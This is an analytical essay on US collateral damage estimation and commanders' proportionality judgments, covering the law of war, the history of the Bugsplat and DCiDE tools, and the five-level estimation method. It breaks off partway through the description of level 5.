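# Automated collateral damage estimation and commanders' proportionality judgment

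## What the law asks before a strike, and who answers

Collateral damage estimation (CDE) means predicting the civilian harm that a planned strike will cause. Analysts use standard tables and software to produce a forecast from what they know about the weapon, the point it will hit, and the people and buildings nearby. The forecast may include an estimated number of casualties. It goes to a commander, who must apply the law of war's rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Lawyers call this harm incidental because the attacker is aiming at something else, and soldiers tend to call it collateral damage.

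Suppose an enemy command post stands beside an apartment block. An analyst estimates that the planned bomb would cause eight civilian casualties, counting deaths and injuries together. The commander must decide whether to approve the strike.

The commander mostly needs facts, or guesses at them, such as whether the building is really a command post, whether anyone is using it tonight, how many people are at home in the flats, and how far the fragments will fly. Longer observation and better weapons tests can improve these answers, and afterwards, at least in principle, someone can count the casualties. Whether eight casualties are too many for this command post is a question of value that more observation cannot settle, and two officers who agree on every fact may still disagree about it.

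### The wording of the rule

States first wrote the proportionality rule into a treaty in 1977, in article 51(5)(b) of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, 1977). It bans any attack that "may be expected" to incidentally kill or injure civilians, damage civilian objects, or both, if the harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 repeats this test twice. Those who plan or decide on an attack must not launch one that fails the test, and if the failure becomes apparent only later, the attack must be cancelled or suspended.

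The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol. But Gillard (2018), in the Chatham House study *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, reports general agreement that proportionality is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed. Lawyers disagree about whether the customary rule matches the Protocol word for word.

The word "expected" makes the test forward-looking. Gisel, in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, the report of a 2016 expert meeting in Quebec, stresses that commanders decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The legal standard is what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from that information. A strike may therefore be lawful even if it kills thirty people whom nobody could have known about, or unlawful even if by luck it kills no one.

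Gillard counts any harm that would not happen but for the attack, as long as the attacker could foresee it. She makes one exception, for harm that another party inflicts and that does not come from the attack's physical effects. The assessment therefore includes harm to people the enemy has forced to serve as human shields, but not to prisoners the enemy executes in revenge. Harm can also count when it follows in several steps. If a strike on a power station stops the water purification plant and people fall ill, the illness belongs in the assessment. The word "direct" in the treaty applies only to the advantage.

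The advantage must be military, so political or economic gains and lower morale among the enemy's civilians do not count. It must also be more than speculative, and Gillard gives it less weight the less likely it is. A command post that the enemy may have abandoned yesterday counts for less than one with its radios on. Many states add that they assess the advantage of an attack "considered as a whole". If the enemy has four command posts and any one of them can do the work of the others, destroying one achieves little, so a commander may treat the four strikes as a single attack. The assessment must then include the civilian harm from all four, because Gillard insists that harm and advantage be assessed on the same basis.

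The treaty gives no ratio or number for "excessive", and civilian harm and military advantage share no unit of measurement. Gillard calls the standard wide but not indeterminate, meaning that reasonable people can differ over a broad middle range, while some attacks are plainly excessive and others plainly not. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which Gisel quotes, adds that the interests of the civilian population should prevail where there is reason to hesitate. The Protocol itself does not contain that rule. It contains presumptions for doubt about whether a person is a civilian, or whether a house or a school is serving the enemy, but none for doubt about whether harm would be excessive.

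### Precautions come first

Article 57 also sets out separate duties, known as precautions in attack. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics to avoid incidental harm, or at least minimize it. They must give civilians effective warning unless circumstances rule it out. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Gillard allows that armed forces may take these steps in different orders, but there is a reason to assess proportionality last. The assessment covers the harm that remains once the attacker has done what is feasible to reduce it.

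These duties apply even when the harm would not be excessive. Suppose the command post directs the defence of an entire city, so that eight casualties would clearly pass the proportionality test. Suppose also that the estimate falls to two at ten in the morning, when most of the residents are out, and that waiting until then would bring no military disadvantage. A strike at midnight would still be unlawful, because the attacker could have spared six people. According to Gisel's report, incidental harm is lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive.

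Calculation suits this part of the job because it compares like with like. If one option is expected to cause eight casualties and another two, a table of weapon effects can help a planner choose between bombs, fuzes or angles of approach. The table can't help weigh eight casualties against the military advantage of destroying a command post.

"Feasible" gives the attacker some room, though less than it may seem. Quéguiner (2006), writing as a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that these duties are binding and that a state that breaks them is internationally responsible. In his reading, attackers don't have to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but they must make systematic use of the best means reasonably available and seek more information when in doubt. This applies to the target's surroundings as well as the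 target, because an attacker who doesn't know about a nearby apartment block can't weigh the expected harm to civilians there.

### The people in the chain

Five roles are involved in deciding whether to strike, though titles differ between forces. The target analyst compiles a file on the command post, covering what the building is, who uses it, which part of it matters and how hitting it would serve the commander's objectives. The weapons planner (Americans say "weaponeer") works out which weapon, and how many, would do the intended damage. The estimate analyst predicts what that choice would do to everyone else nearby. The legal adviser gives an opinion on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders that say when and by whose authority force may be used. The approving commander then decides whether the strike goes ahead.

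Collateral damage analysts receive specialist training, but it is short. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a US military briefing, outlines a 40-hour course that includes eight hours of practical exercises and a four-hour examination. The briefing also has a chart of the approval process in Afghanistan. A unit requests a strike, a targets cell takes up the request, analysts complete the estimate, staff brief the commander, and the commander approves or disapproves. The chart has no box for the legal adviser, although US doctrine gives that officer a role in targeting recommendations and decisions.

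Article 57 places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which covers more than just the person who approves it. Quéguiner finds a separate level of liability for each link in the chain leading to a strike. The intelligence service is responsible for unreliable information. The commander need not have seen the building in person, but is responsible for a wrong decision if the information was good and the error came from incompetence, negligence or bad faith.

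The law is less settled on how far down the chain of command these duties reach. Some states declared, on joining the Protocol, that certain precautions apply only at or above a given level of command. In remarks from a round table in Sanremo, published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), the speaker rejects that limit and says the duty falls on anyone with the authority and practical ability to take precautions. The speaker also says the duty continues until the attack and sometimes during it. On that view, a pilot who sees a school bus pull up beside the command post, and who can still divert the bomb, is legally required to do so.

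### Where the estimate enters

The US armed forces organise all this work in a joint targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), their doctrine on the subject, divides it into six phases, some of which may overlap:

1. The commander sets objectives and issues guidance, including priorities and any powers of approval that subordinates will hold.
2. Analysts study the enemy's forces, propose targets and check them against the guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement.
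3. Planners match weapons or other means to the vulnerable parts of each target and estimate the effects.
4. The commander approves, rejects or amends a list of targets in order of priority, and staff assign forces to them.
5. Units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. Staff assess what the strikes achieved and what collateral damage they did, and may recommend striking again.

In phase 3, planners identify the target's weak points, assign weapons to them, and discard the pairings that are not feasible. They then estimate the effects of the remaining options, including incidental harm. This estimate goes into the target file for phase 4, along with the intelligence on the target, the weapons calculations and the probability that the weapon will reach the target. Doctrine calls for an estimate for each type of weapon under consideration, so the commander in the apartment block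 case might see one figure for a large bomb and a lower one for a small bomb.

In phase 4 the commander approves a list of targets, and the draft may contain more than the force can strike in the period. Treating one building as a separate decision is therefore a simplification. On a busy day the commander's attention is also limited, and a short figure on a summary sheet is easier to take in than a long argument about the value of a command post.

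### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

This cycle suits deliberate targeting, in which staff know of the target well ahead and either plan the strike for a set time or keep it ready on call. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up or become reachable during current operations, usually within the present 24-hour period. Staff then follow a compressed sequence that the Joint Chiefs of Staff call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the "fix" step, they confirm that this is the intended target, which is called positive identification. In the "target" step, they estimate collateral damage, complete the legal check, choose the weapon and obtain approval for the strike.

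The same law applies to planned and dynamic strikes, but Gillard explains that they differ in how much information is reasonably available and which precautions are feasible. US doctrine also applies the same general standards of diligence to both, while allowing that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail. It advises commanders to make as many decisions as possible in advance. Much of the deliberation about a fleeting target therefore happens before anyone has seen it, in the commander's guidance on which targets matter most and how much risk to civilians is acceptable in hitting them.

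Quéguiner relays a Human Rights Watch finding that, in the 2003 war in Iraq, the US process for assessing collateral damage usually worked rather well for planned targets. For emerging targets, the group found, there was too little time for precise assessments, and disproportionate bombing was often the result. The claim that the bombing was disproportionate deserves some caution, because judging that requires knowing what advantage the commander anticipated, and outsiders seldom do. They can establish the shortage of time much more easily.

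### One side of the scale

However much time the staff have, the estimate covers only the expected harm to civilians. A forecast of eight casualties in the apartment block doesn't measure the military value of the command post, which the commander has to judge from the target file and their own understanding of the battle. The estimate of civilian harm is also incomplete. US analysts estimate casualties only at the last of the procedure's five levels, using the area affected, the likely density of people in it and a casualty factor. These inputs leave out later harm, such as patients who fall ill a week after the strike because the power failed.

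The Joint Staff briefing reduces the method to five questions. Four are mostly factual: whether the target is positively identified, what protected people and objects lie within the weapon's reach, whether another weapon or method would spare them, and how many civilians the strike would injure or kill. The fifth combines, in a single sentence, whether the harm would be excessive and whether the decision has to go up to the next level of command. The rules of engagement can settle who decides, and may do so with a number, but they cannot settle whether the harm is excessive. A hurried staff could easily treat the answer about who decides as if it also answered whether the harm is excessive.

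In US doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff write that no one will decide whether to authorise a strike, or refer it upward, "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", and that the estimate "informs" the commander's application of proportionality. Whether the estimate informs commanders' deliberation in practice or replaces it remains an open question, and the two can look identical from outside. Two commanders told to expect eight civilian casualties might both approve a strike on a command post, one after considering what the post is worth that week and whether the strike could wait until morning, and the other because the figure is too low to need a superior's approval.

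## How collateral damage software developed

Before planners had software, they drew a circle around the target to show how far the blast would reach, and looked for civilians inside it. Air Force officials described this as the traditional method in The Seattle Times' *"Bugsplat" computer program aims to limit civilian deaths at targets* (2003), published in the weeks before the invasion of Iraq. The circle treats every direction as equally dangerous and doesn't show who is in the buildings. The software that followed dealt mostly with distance and direction, although the best-known American bombing error of the 1991 Gulf War came from not knowing who was inside the target.

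### The Al Firdos bunker

Early on 13 February 1991, two F-117 stealth aircraft each dropped a 2,000-pound laser-guided bomb on the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which US officials took for a command post. Civilians had been sheltering on its top floor at night. West (2020) estimates that about 400 people died and fifteen survived in *An Analysis of the Al Firdos Bunker Strike*, a US Army monograph.

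The planning had been careful by the standards of the time. A cell of planners, lawyers and logisticians sorted targets into categories and decided how much damage to inflict on each, which determined which bomb and aircraft to use. Pilots had orders to bring their bombs home if they couldn't get a clear fix on the target, and a bomb that struck the right building in the wrong place counted as a miss. At Al Firdos both bombs hit where the planners intended. The surrounding neighbourhood, which included a school and a mosque, escaped damage.

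The planners had estimated the blast correctly but misjudged who was inside, so a better circle would not have changed the outcome. West blames heavy reliance on aerial surveillance and intercepted signals, with no publicly acknowledged human source in the city, and suspects that the F-117's earlier successes had made planners less thorough. Accounts of the building also differ. Iraq called it an air-raid shelter, while an engineer from the Swedish firm that built it described a civilian shelter above a communications centre. *Newsweek* reported that allied intelligence already knew the families of senior officials took refuge there. West does not expect the dispute to be settled until the government declassifies the intelligence files.

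Before the strike, Washington had given commanders in the Gulf wide latitude over what to hit. Immediately afterward, senior officials in Washington sharply cut back the bombing of Baghdad and put downtown targets off limits. Banning strikes on a whole district protects people in other shelters there, but it also protects any real headquarters nearby. It also removes the need to judge each target individually. Officials who wanted to relax such a ban would need some way to tell which targets could be hit with less risk to civilians.

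NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo kept up the pressure for a way to forecast collateral damage. The Seattle Times reports that 78 days of bombing killed more than 500 civilians. *Misfortunes of War* (2006), a RAND study by Larson and Savych, examines two incidents from that war, the attacks on a convoy near Djakovica and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Both involved mistakes about what the target was, which predicting the blast pattern could not have corrected. The study also attributes part of officials' growing concern about civilian deaths to a belief that such incidents weaken public support for a war. If so, commanders had political as well as legal reasons to want a forecast.

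### Bugsplat

The program meant to improve on the circle came from a joint military analysis centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, and was approved around the end of 2002. Its formal name was FAST-CD (Fast Assessment Strike Tool – Collateral Damage), but most people called it Bugsplat because the shapes it drew looked like squashed insects.

The software modelled the damage from a bomb of a particular type and size, dropped by a particular aircraft at a given altitude, and took account of the terrain and the object struck. If the predicted damage reached a civilian building, planners could try a smaller bomb, a delayed fuze that lets the bomb bury itself before it explodes, or a different aircraft or angle of attack.

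The output was irregular because bombs don't scatter their effects evenly. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015), a later edition of the US standard, reports weapons tests in which most of the lethal effects fell ahead of the bomb, in its direction of travel. Walls, trees and sometimes rising ground also stop fragments on some sides. A circle wide enough for the most dangerous direction therefore includes ground where the risk is much lower. If the apartment block from the earlier example lay just inside the circle around the command post, a bomb travelling away from the block might still leave it outside the irregular shape. The planner would then have an option that the circle didn't show.

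The planner could use that option to spare the block, or to drop a larger bomb. Officials told The Seattle Times that the program could in some cases "embolden" commanders to order bigger bombs than they would have chosen with the older method. Brigadier General Kelvin Coppock, intelligence director of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, said it would let them strike the targets they wanted "with confidence that we're not going to cause collateral damage". That was too much confidence, because the program modelled what a bomb would do, and civilians had died at Al Firdos even though the bombs did exactly what the planners expected.

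Bugsplat was also fast, taking five to ten minutes per run. If questions remained, planners could send the strike to Dahlgren, which had more sophisticated tools but needed at least four hours. The plan for Iraq called for about 3,000 precision-guided bombs and missiles in the first two days. If every weapon had needed its own check, Bugsplat would have taken 250 to 500 hours of running time, and Dahlgren at least 12,000. The comparison is rough, since one analysis may cover several weapons and Dahlgren could work on several targets at once. With Bugsplat, planners could model the blast for a long list of targets and send only the harder cases to the experts at Dahlgren.

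Nobody had yet used the program in war, and some defence experts doubted that it would help much with targets that appear suddenly, such as mobile missile launchers. Sarah Sewall, who was directing a Harvard study of civilian suffering in war, expected the military to learn as it went.

Brigadier General Charles Dunlap, the senior Air Force lawyer at Langley Air Force Base, called the tools great but said commanders "can't abdicate to computers these kinds of decisions". He also pointed out that the software would leave a record of the options, so commanders who departed from it would have to explain themselves later. The record helps anyone checking whether a smaller bomb was available. But it also gives commanders a reason to follow the software against their own judgment if they have to explain only the decisions that overrule it.

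The nickname "Bugsplat" drew criticism at once. *Bugsplat*, a hostile Village Voice column from March 2003, suggested that it quite likely referred to what happens to people within range of the explosion. Air Force officials said the name came from the shapes on the screen. Their account is plausible, since the listed features of the Air Force's weapon delivery software included a "Bugsplat plot capability", but the word was a poor choice for a tool meant to protect people.

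### The written standard

The military also standardised the estimation method, because software alone could not ensure that analysts in different commands would reach the same answer. In its report for 2005, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, recorded a revised method from the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, which publishes US data on weapons' effects. A year later, DOT&E's *Live Fire Test and Evaluation Program* described the updated estimation tools as accurate enough for local theatre commanders to approve strikes.

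After Al Firdos, Washington had taken tighter control of targeting in Baghdad. In the 2003 war, decisions on strikes with high casualty estimates could still go up the chain of command. Better tools now gave the Pentagon a reason to leave more decisions to commanders in the field. However, DOT&E oversees the programme that produces the tools, so its assessment of their accuracy is internal.

In August 2007 the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a manual on estimating damage and casualties from precision, unguided and cluster weapons. Eighteen months later they replaced it with an instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009). The instruction combined the estimation method with the previously separate policy on no-strike lists, which record hospitals, places of worship and other protected sites.

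The 2009 instruction also set standards for training and certifying analysts. It required new reference tables at least twice a year and imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if the area seemed unchanged. It authorised two programs, FAST-CD and an existing system for coordinating fires. And it warned commanders against treating the output as "an exact science", because it relies on test data, computer models and combat observations that all contain error.

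Revised instructions followed in October 2012 and December 2015. The 2015 edition drew on operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya and on the campaign against Islamic State. Among other changes, it gave analysts a way to estimate what share of a large building a strike would affect when the building has both military and civilian uses. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2021) dates the next edition to April 2018. Another came out in 2021, and the current one dates from July 2024.

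Despite the enthusiasm for Bugsplat, the standard method kept using circles. Its basic unit is the collateral effects radius, the distance from a weapon's impact within which the risk to civilians or buildings exceeds a set level. Analysts look up the radius in a table and measure it from the aimpoint or the edge of the target. The ground inside is the collateral hazard area. Under the 2009 instruction, every estimate had to use these radii, even if a commander also wanted to try something else. The makers of the tables round the values up for simplicity and caution. Analysts adjust for direction of attack and shielding later. The military gave up some detail to get a method it could teach in a week and apply the same way everywhere.

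### Counting people, and joining up the tools

A radius shows which buildings are at risk but not how many people are in them. To estimate this, analysts use population density tables, which give typical figures for each building use. The 2009 instruction made the regional commands responsible for maintaining current tables. By 2015 the commands were sending their priorities to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Observation of who uses a place can replace the standard figure. Under the 2015 instruction, analysts treat some structures as if they were poor rural housing when observation isn't possible.

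These tables address part of what went wrong at Al Firdos, because using them requires someone to estimate how many people are nearby. The 2015 procedure also requires a casualty estimate for every target known to serve both military and civilian purposes. These measures could have saved the people in the bunker only if someone had first found out they were there.

Meanwhile the software grew into a single system. The Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool, or DCiDE, produces the estimate and draws the radii on an image for whoever approves the strike. In its report for 2018, DOT&E listed DCiDE separately from the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, a target imagery program. A year later DOT&E described the Engine as a single tool that locates the target, chooses the weapon and estimates the collateral damage through DCiDE. An analyst could then move from a photograph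 to a finished strike graphic without leaving the program. That saves time and reduces copying errors, but it may also remove a hand-off at which a colleague would have asked a question.

The group behind the tools keeps improving their physics. In 2022, according to DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, new data narrowed the error margins in the radius tables, and the group added radii for bombs that explode on contact or just above the ground. Flying debris has been a harder problem. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged in 2015 that nobody had characterised the debris a blast throws out, although troops had seen that it was a significant hazard. DOT&E's report for 2025, the latest in the series, describes a test that set off a munition buried beneath a two-storey building to measure the debris.

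By then the group's weapons tools had more than 18,000 user accounts and had supported over 500 strike packages. DOT&E counts about 3,600 weapons in the year's three most visible operations alone. The group had updated DCiDE to match the 2024 instruction and was building a cloud version of the Engine. It also supplied tools and data for training in 14 partner countries. These tools are conventional software that looks up values and runs engineering models. AI targeting platforms such as Maven have a separate history.

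### What people still do by hand

The method has never depended on a computer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write in the 2015 instruction that analysts can use it "with or without the aid of an automated CDE tool" and may judge by eye whether a wall or another building would shield civilians. US Central Command, which ran the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that the method is neither an algorithm nor a computer program, and that DCiDE needs direct input from trained analysts.

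Training still follows that principle. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) sets out twelve hours of practical exercises. Students have 90 minutes for the practical exam if they use an electronic worksheet and 105 if they use a calculator. Anyone who scores below 80 per cent must repeat the whole course. The lesson on automated tools lasts one hour, comes after the exams and doesn't count towards qualification, which the school attributes to software limits at individual training sites. A qualified analyst has therefore shown that they can produce an estimate without DCiDE and should be able to notice when its answer looks wrong.

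But working by hand doesn't necessarily involve more deliberation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the method "a rigid process" in 2009, and someone with a calculator follows the same steps as the software. Analysts use their judgment mostly in choosing the inputs, such as whether to count a shed as habitable, or whether to base the estimate on the nearest building or a flimsier one further away. The 2015 instruction allows either building, notes that the flimsier one may produce a higher casualty figure, and tells analysts to brief the commander on their assumptions. A commander who hears only the figure won't know that another reasonable analyst might have produced a different one.

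When there is no time for a formal estimate, a forward observer, an air controller or the aircrew can make what the military calls a field estimate, usually by voice, using tables drawn from the same method. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a degraded mode that carries more risk, and they want at least one certified analyst in the approval chain. Field estimates were still the official fallback for sudden targets twelve years after experts doubted that Bugsplat would help with them.

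## How an estimate is made, level by level

The most detailed public account of the US method is a 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, CJCSI 3160.01B, which the Pentagon has since released. Defense Daily describes the 2018 edition as classified, and no text of the 2021 edition (CJCSI 3160.01D) or the 2024 edition appears to be public. Students on the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course* (2026) need a secret clearance and must read the instruction before they start. Some details in the 2015 text are probably out of date. For example, it includes a casualty cut-off, the estimated number of civilian casualties above which a higher authority must approve the strike. Defense Daily reports that US doctrine dropped this cut-off in 2018.

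### Five questions

In full, the five questions that staff must answer before they strike any target are:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects, human shields or serious environmental hazards within reach of the weapon?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause?
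5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and do the rules of engagement send the decision to a higher commander?

Analysts work through these questions in five levels. They deal with identification and surroundings at level 1, look for a less harmful way to strike at levels 2 to 4, and estimate casualties at level 5. The analysis stops as soon as one level gives an acceptable result. This is meant to save time by making all five levels unnecessary for most strikes, but the instruction has no figures on how often the analysis stops early.

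In its 2009 briefing, the Joint Staff had analysts ask whether they could identify the target themselves. By 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had reworded this question, explaining that identification is mainly someone else's job and the analyst only confirms that it has happened. They add in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. An analyst can therefore calculate everything correctly and still produce an estimate for the wrong building.

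### The circle and the errors inside it

At each of the first four levels, the analyst looks up a collateral effects radius and uses it to draw a hazard area on an image of the target. The radius has to cover both how far the weapon's effects reach and how far from the intended point the weapon might land.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish two sources of error. Delivery error is the weapon's own inaccuracy, which they express as the radius around the aimpoint within which 90 per cent of weapons should land (CE90). Target location error comes from the coordinates. Its 90 per cent figure (TLE90) is the radius around the recorded position within which the target really lies nine times out of ten. The makers of the tables combine the two as a root sum of squares:

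TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

For example, using invented numbers, a delivery error of 6 metres and a location error of 8 metres give a total error of 10 metres. The total is less than their sum of 14 metres because the two errors are rarely both large and in the same direction. The table-makers then combine the total error with the reach of the weapon's most dangerous effect. For cluster weapons, they also allow for the spread of the smaller bombs.

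The analyst measures the radius from the aimpoint, from the outline of the target, or from the edge of the area where a salvo of shells or unguided bombs should fall. Nobody knows exactly where a moving vehicle will be when the weapon arrives, so the analyst may instead draw the circles around the civilian buildings along its likely route. The result is "low" if the crew can be reasonably confident of hitting the vehicle outside all of those circles.

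If the hazard area contains nothing civilian, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Under the method, the strike may then go ahead, subject to that level's restrictions. If the area does contain something civilian, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves up a level. At levels 1 to 4, "high" means only that more analysis is needed, so a target can be rated high at all four levels and still end up low. Only level 5 can produce a final "high". If a target has several aimpoints, the most serious result among them applies to the whole target.

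### What "low" promises

At levels 1 to 3, the radius is the distance beyond which someone standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform should have less than a 10 per cent probability of a serious wound. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a serious wound as one that incapacitates the person and needs treatment at a medical facility, so the 10 per cent limit excludes lesser wounds.

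A "low" estimate thus allows for some risk. Suppose ten people stand just beyond the line, each with a 9 per cent risk of a serious wound. On average, about one of them would be seriously wounded, yet the estimate would be "low" and would contain no casualty figure. The real risk is probably smaller in most cases, because the radius already includes an allowance for error, the table-makers round it up, and the danger falls with distance, but it isn't zero. A chart in the 2009 Joint Staff briefing nonetheless has "no" for casualties at each of levels 1 to 4 and "yes" only at level 5, so an analyst who reports "low" is in effect reporting a small risk as none.

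### Level 1: what is there

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call level 1 the most important and complex step, although it involves almost no arithmetic. The analyst confirms that someone has identified the target, outlines it on an image, and checks that it is a valid military target under the rules of engagement. If the target is unidentified or invalid, the process stops.

Next, the analyst checks whether the target also serves civilians, as a power station or telephone exchange might. Any such dual-use target needs a level 5 casualty estimate, even if nothing else is nearby, because civilians may be inside it. Analysts count everyone in the building as a civilian unless they have more specific intelligence.

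Level 1 comes next and uses a single radius, large enough to cover nearly every non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. The analyst searches the circle for anything civilian. Buildings of any size count unless they are clearly uninhabitable. Tents count as outdoor places because canvas doesn't stop fragments. Raised canals count because a breach could cause a flood. Cemeteries are in the more sensitive of the two categories of protected site, and an analyst who expects nobody to be in one should record the observations supporting that estimate.

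Analysts must judge why human shields are at a target. In the US view, civilians who deliberately place themselves in the way of an attack are taking part in the fighting, so analysts leave them out of the count. The count includes people whom the enemy has forced or tricked into being there, and anyone whose reasons are unknown. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2009) had mentioned only force, not trickery, but gave the same rule for unknown reasons. Watching people over time may help analysts tell a volunteer from a hostage, but an image of people on a roof won't.

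The analyst also looks for places that could release something dangerous, such as a chemical plant, a refinery or a dam. Specialists outside the targeting staff analyze these hazards. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency models toxic plumes, the National Center for Medical Intelligence assesses threats to health, and the Naval Oceanographic Office assesses floods. If the target itself is the hazard, or if planners can't keep the weapon's effects away from a hazard nearby, these agencies estimate the casualties and the analyst adds their figure to the total at level 5. Otherwise, the specialist analysis is optional, and its figure appears only as a note outside the total, with a warning box on the image in case the weapon goes astray.

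A target that passes all these checks is rated "CDE 1 Low", and commanders may use almost any conventional weapon against it without tactical restrictions. The command post from the earlier example fails because the apartment block next door is bound to lie inside a circle sized for the largest bomb in the inventory.

### Levels 2 and 3: which weapon

At level 2, the analyst checks whether limiting the strike to precision-guided weapons would produce a low estimate. The analyst uses one of two radii, one for weapons with a single warhead and the other for cluster weapons. Each is the largest radius of any guided weapon of that type. The analyst can measure from the outline of the whole target, which is useful before anyone has chosen aimpoints. If the result is high, measuring from the individual aimpoints may give a smaller area. If the result is low, planners can use any guided weapon of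 that type, with a few exceptions. The analyst skips this level for unguided bombs and artillery.

At level 3, the analyst looks at a particular warhead and fuze. For many warheads on guided weapons, the table lists two radii. One applies when the weapon bursts in the air or on the surface, where the main danger to people outdoors is flying fragments. The other applies when the fuze delays the explosion until the warhead is underground or inside a solid building. The ground or the walls then absorb the fragments, and the main danger comes from earth and rubble. For both radii, the table-makers assume the least accurate guidance system the warhead might carry.

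The analyst measures the distance from the aimpoint to the nearest civilian object. If the radius is no larger than that distance, the result is low. The strike must then use the assessed fuze setting and either the assessed warhead or one with a smaller radius.

Estimates for unguided weapons need more detail. For bombs, the radius depends on the aircraft as well as the warhead. For artillery, it depends on the gun, shell, fuze and range, and on whether an observer will correct the fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that correcting fire this way increases the risk, partly because the first rounds are fired to show how far off the aim is and can land away from the target.

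The restrictions accumulate from level to level. At level 1 a pilot may use any weapon the aircraft carries. By level 3 the pilot may need a particular bomb with a particular fuze, and a bomb set to explode underground may not do the damage the mission requires. The Joint Chiefs describe this as a balance among the risks to civilians, the mission and friendly forces.

The analyst and the weapons planner work out much of that balance between them. If a result is too high, the analyst must discuss other options with the planner, and neither may reduce the danger to civilians in a way that defeats the purpose of the strike. When the desired effect rules out a delayed fuze, the analyst usually skips level 4 and goes straight to estimating casualties. The two specialists have then decided that a safer fuze would sacrifice too much military effect, before the commander has seen a figure. They may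 well be right, but a commander who wants to decide personally how much military effect to give up for civilian safety would have to ask what they ruled out and why.

### Level 4: from people to buildings

At level 4, the analyst measures the danger to a building instead of the danger to a person in the open. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assume that civilians will be indoors, where walls give them some protection from fragments, and that collapsing structures and debris will cause most of the harm. They assume this partly because nobody can predict where every passer-by will be. Analysts must still count crowds they can foresee, such as the spectators at a football match or a parade.

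If an outdoor place of this kind lies inside the level 3 area, the target goes to level 5 regardless of the result at level 4. A park beside the command post would send the target to level 5 even if every building nearby were safe. If buildings are also at risk, the analyst still completes level 4 because it helps in choosing the weapon.

The risk limit depends on what is at risk, and the Joint Chiefs word it in two ways. In their overview, the limit is less than 1 per cent "fractional structural damage" from blast, which sounds like an amount of damage. In the appendix on level 4 and in a summary of the tables, it is a less than 1 per cent probability of such damage. A wall that is certain to suffer very slight damage might meet the first limit but not the second. Analysts can ignore the discrepancy because the tables give them a radius either way, but an outsider can't be sure how much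 risk "4 Low" allows.

The analyst has to identify how each nearby building is constructed, because a blast that cracks one kind of wall will bring down another, and the tables list radii by type of construction. If the analyst can't identify the type, the tables give an average value for "unknown" structures. That value is too small for a weak building, although the Joint Chiefs say that the tables contain some allowance for mistakes about construction. They also tell analysts to look hard for a reasonable match before settling for "unknown".

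At this level, guided and unguided bombs must normally explode underground or inside the target. Artillery shells can't bury themselves completely, so the Joint Chiefs exempt them from the rule but strongly discourage their use. The Joint Chiefs also discourage unguided bombs and exclude cluster weapons.

The circle is now often much smaller than it was at level 1. If it still covers half of the apartment block, the result is "CDE 4 High", and only a few options remain before someone has to count the residents.

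### Five ways to reduce the harm

The method includes five mitigation techniques. Fuzes and delivery headings apply at particular levels, while the use of shielding and the choice of a new aimpoint depend on the site's layout.

**Delayed fuzes** reduce blast as well as fragments, at the price of the debris that already counts at level 3.

**Proximity fuzes** detonate the warhead in the air. This reduces the blast on buildings and the chance that a shell will go through a roof, but it spreads fragments more efficiently over anyone outside. A proximity fuze is therefore a good choice for artillery when civilians are indoors, but a bad one when they are in the street.

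**Delivery heading** is the direction from which the weapon arrives. Most of the lethal effects fall ahead of the warhead, and unguided bombs tend to land long or short more than left or right. Planners can therefore reduce the risk by attacking along a line parallel to the civilian building and away from it. Analysts should leave the crew a window of at least 30 degrees. For guided weapons, the heading is only a recommendation. Air defences may make it impractical, and then the command must ignore it, change the weapon, affect the target in some other way or call off the strike.

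**Shielding** means that something solid, such as another building, a wall or thick vegetation, stands between the explosion and the civilians.

**Aimpoint offset** moves the point of impact away from the civilian building so that the circle no longer reaches it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest considering this between levels 4 and 5. They warn that the weapon must still have its intended effect from the new position, and note that an offset sometimes allows the use of a larger warhead. The early software could also have this result.

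Timing becomes a factor at level 5, after the analyst has estimated how many people are present by day and by night. Waiting for a better time of day isn't one of the five techniques.

### Level 5: counting casualties

A target reaches level 5 when no earlier level gives a low result. Some targets must go to level 5 regardless of earlier results, including dual-use buildings, targets with human shields whom planners can't avoid harming, and targets whose destruction would release a hazard. Once a target reaches level 5, it stays there even if the estimate is very small.

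The analyst lists every building or outdoor place that the weapon could affect and calculates for each:

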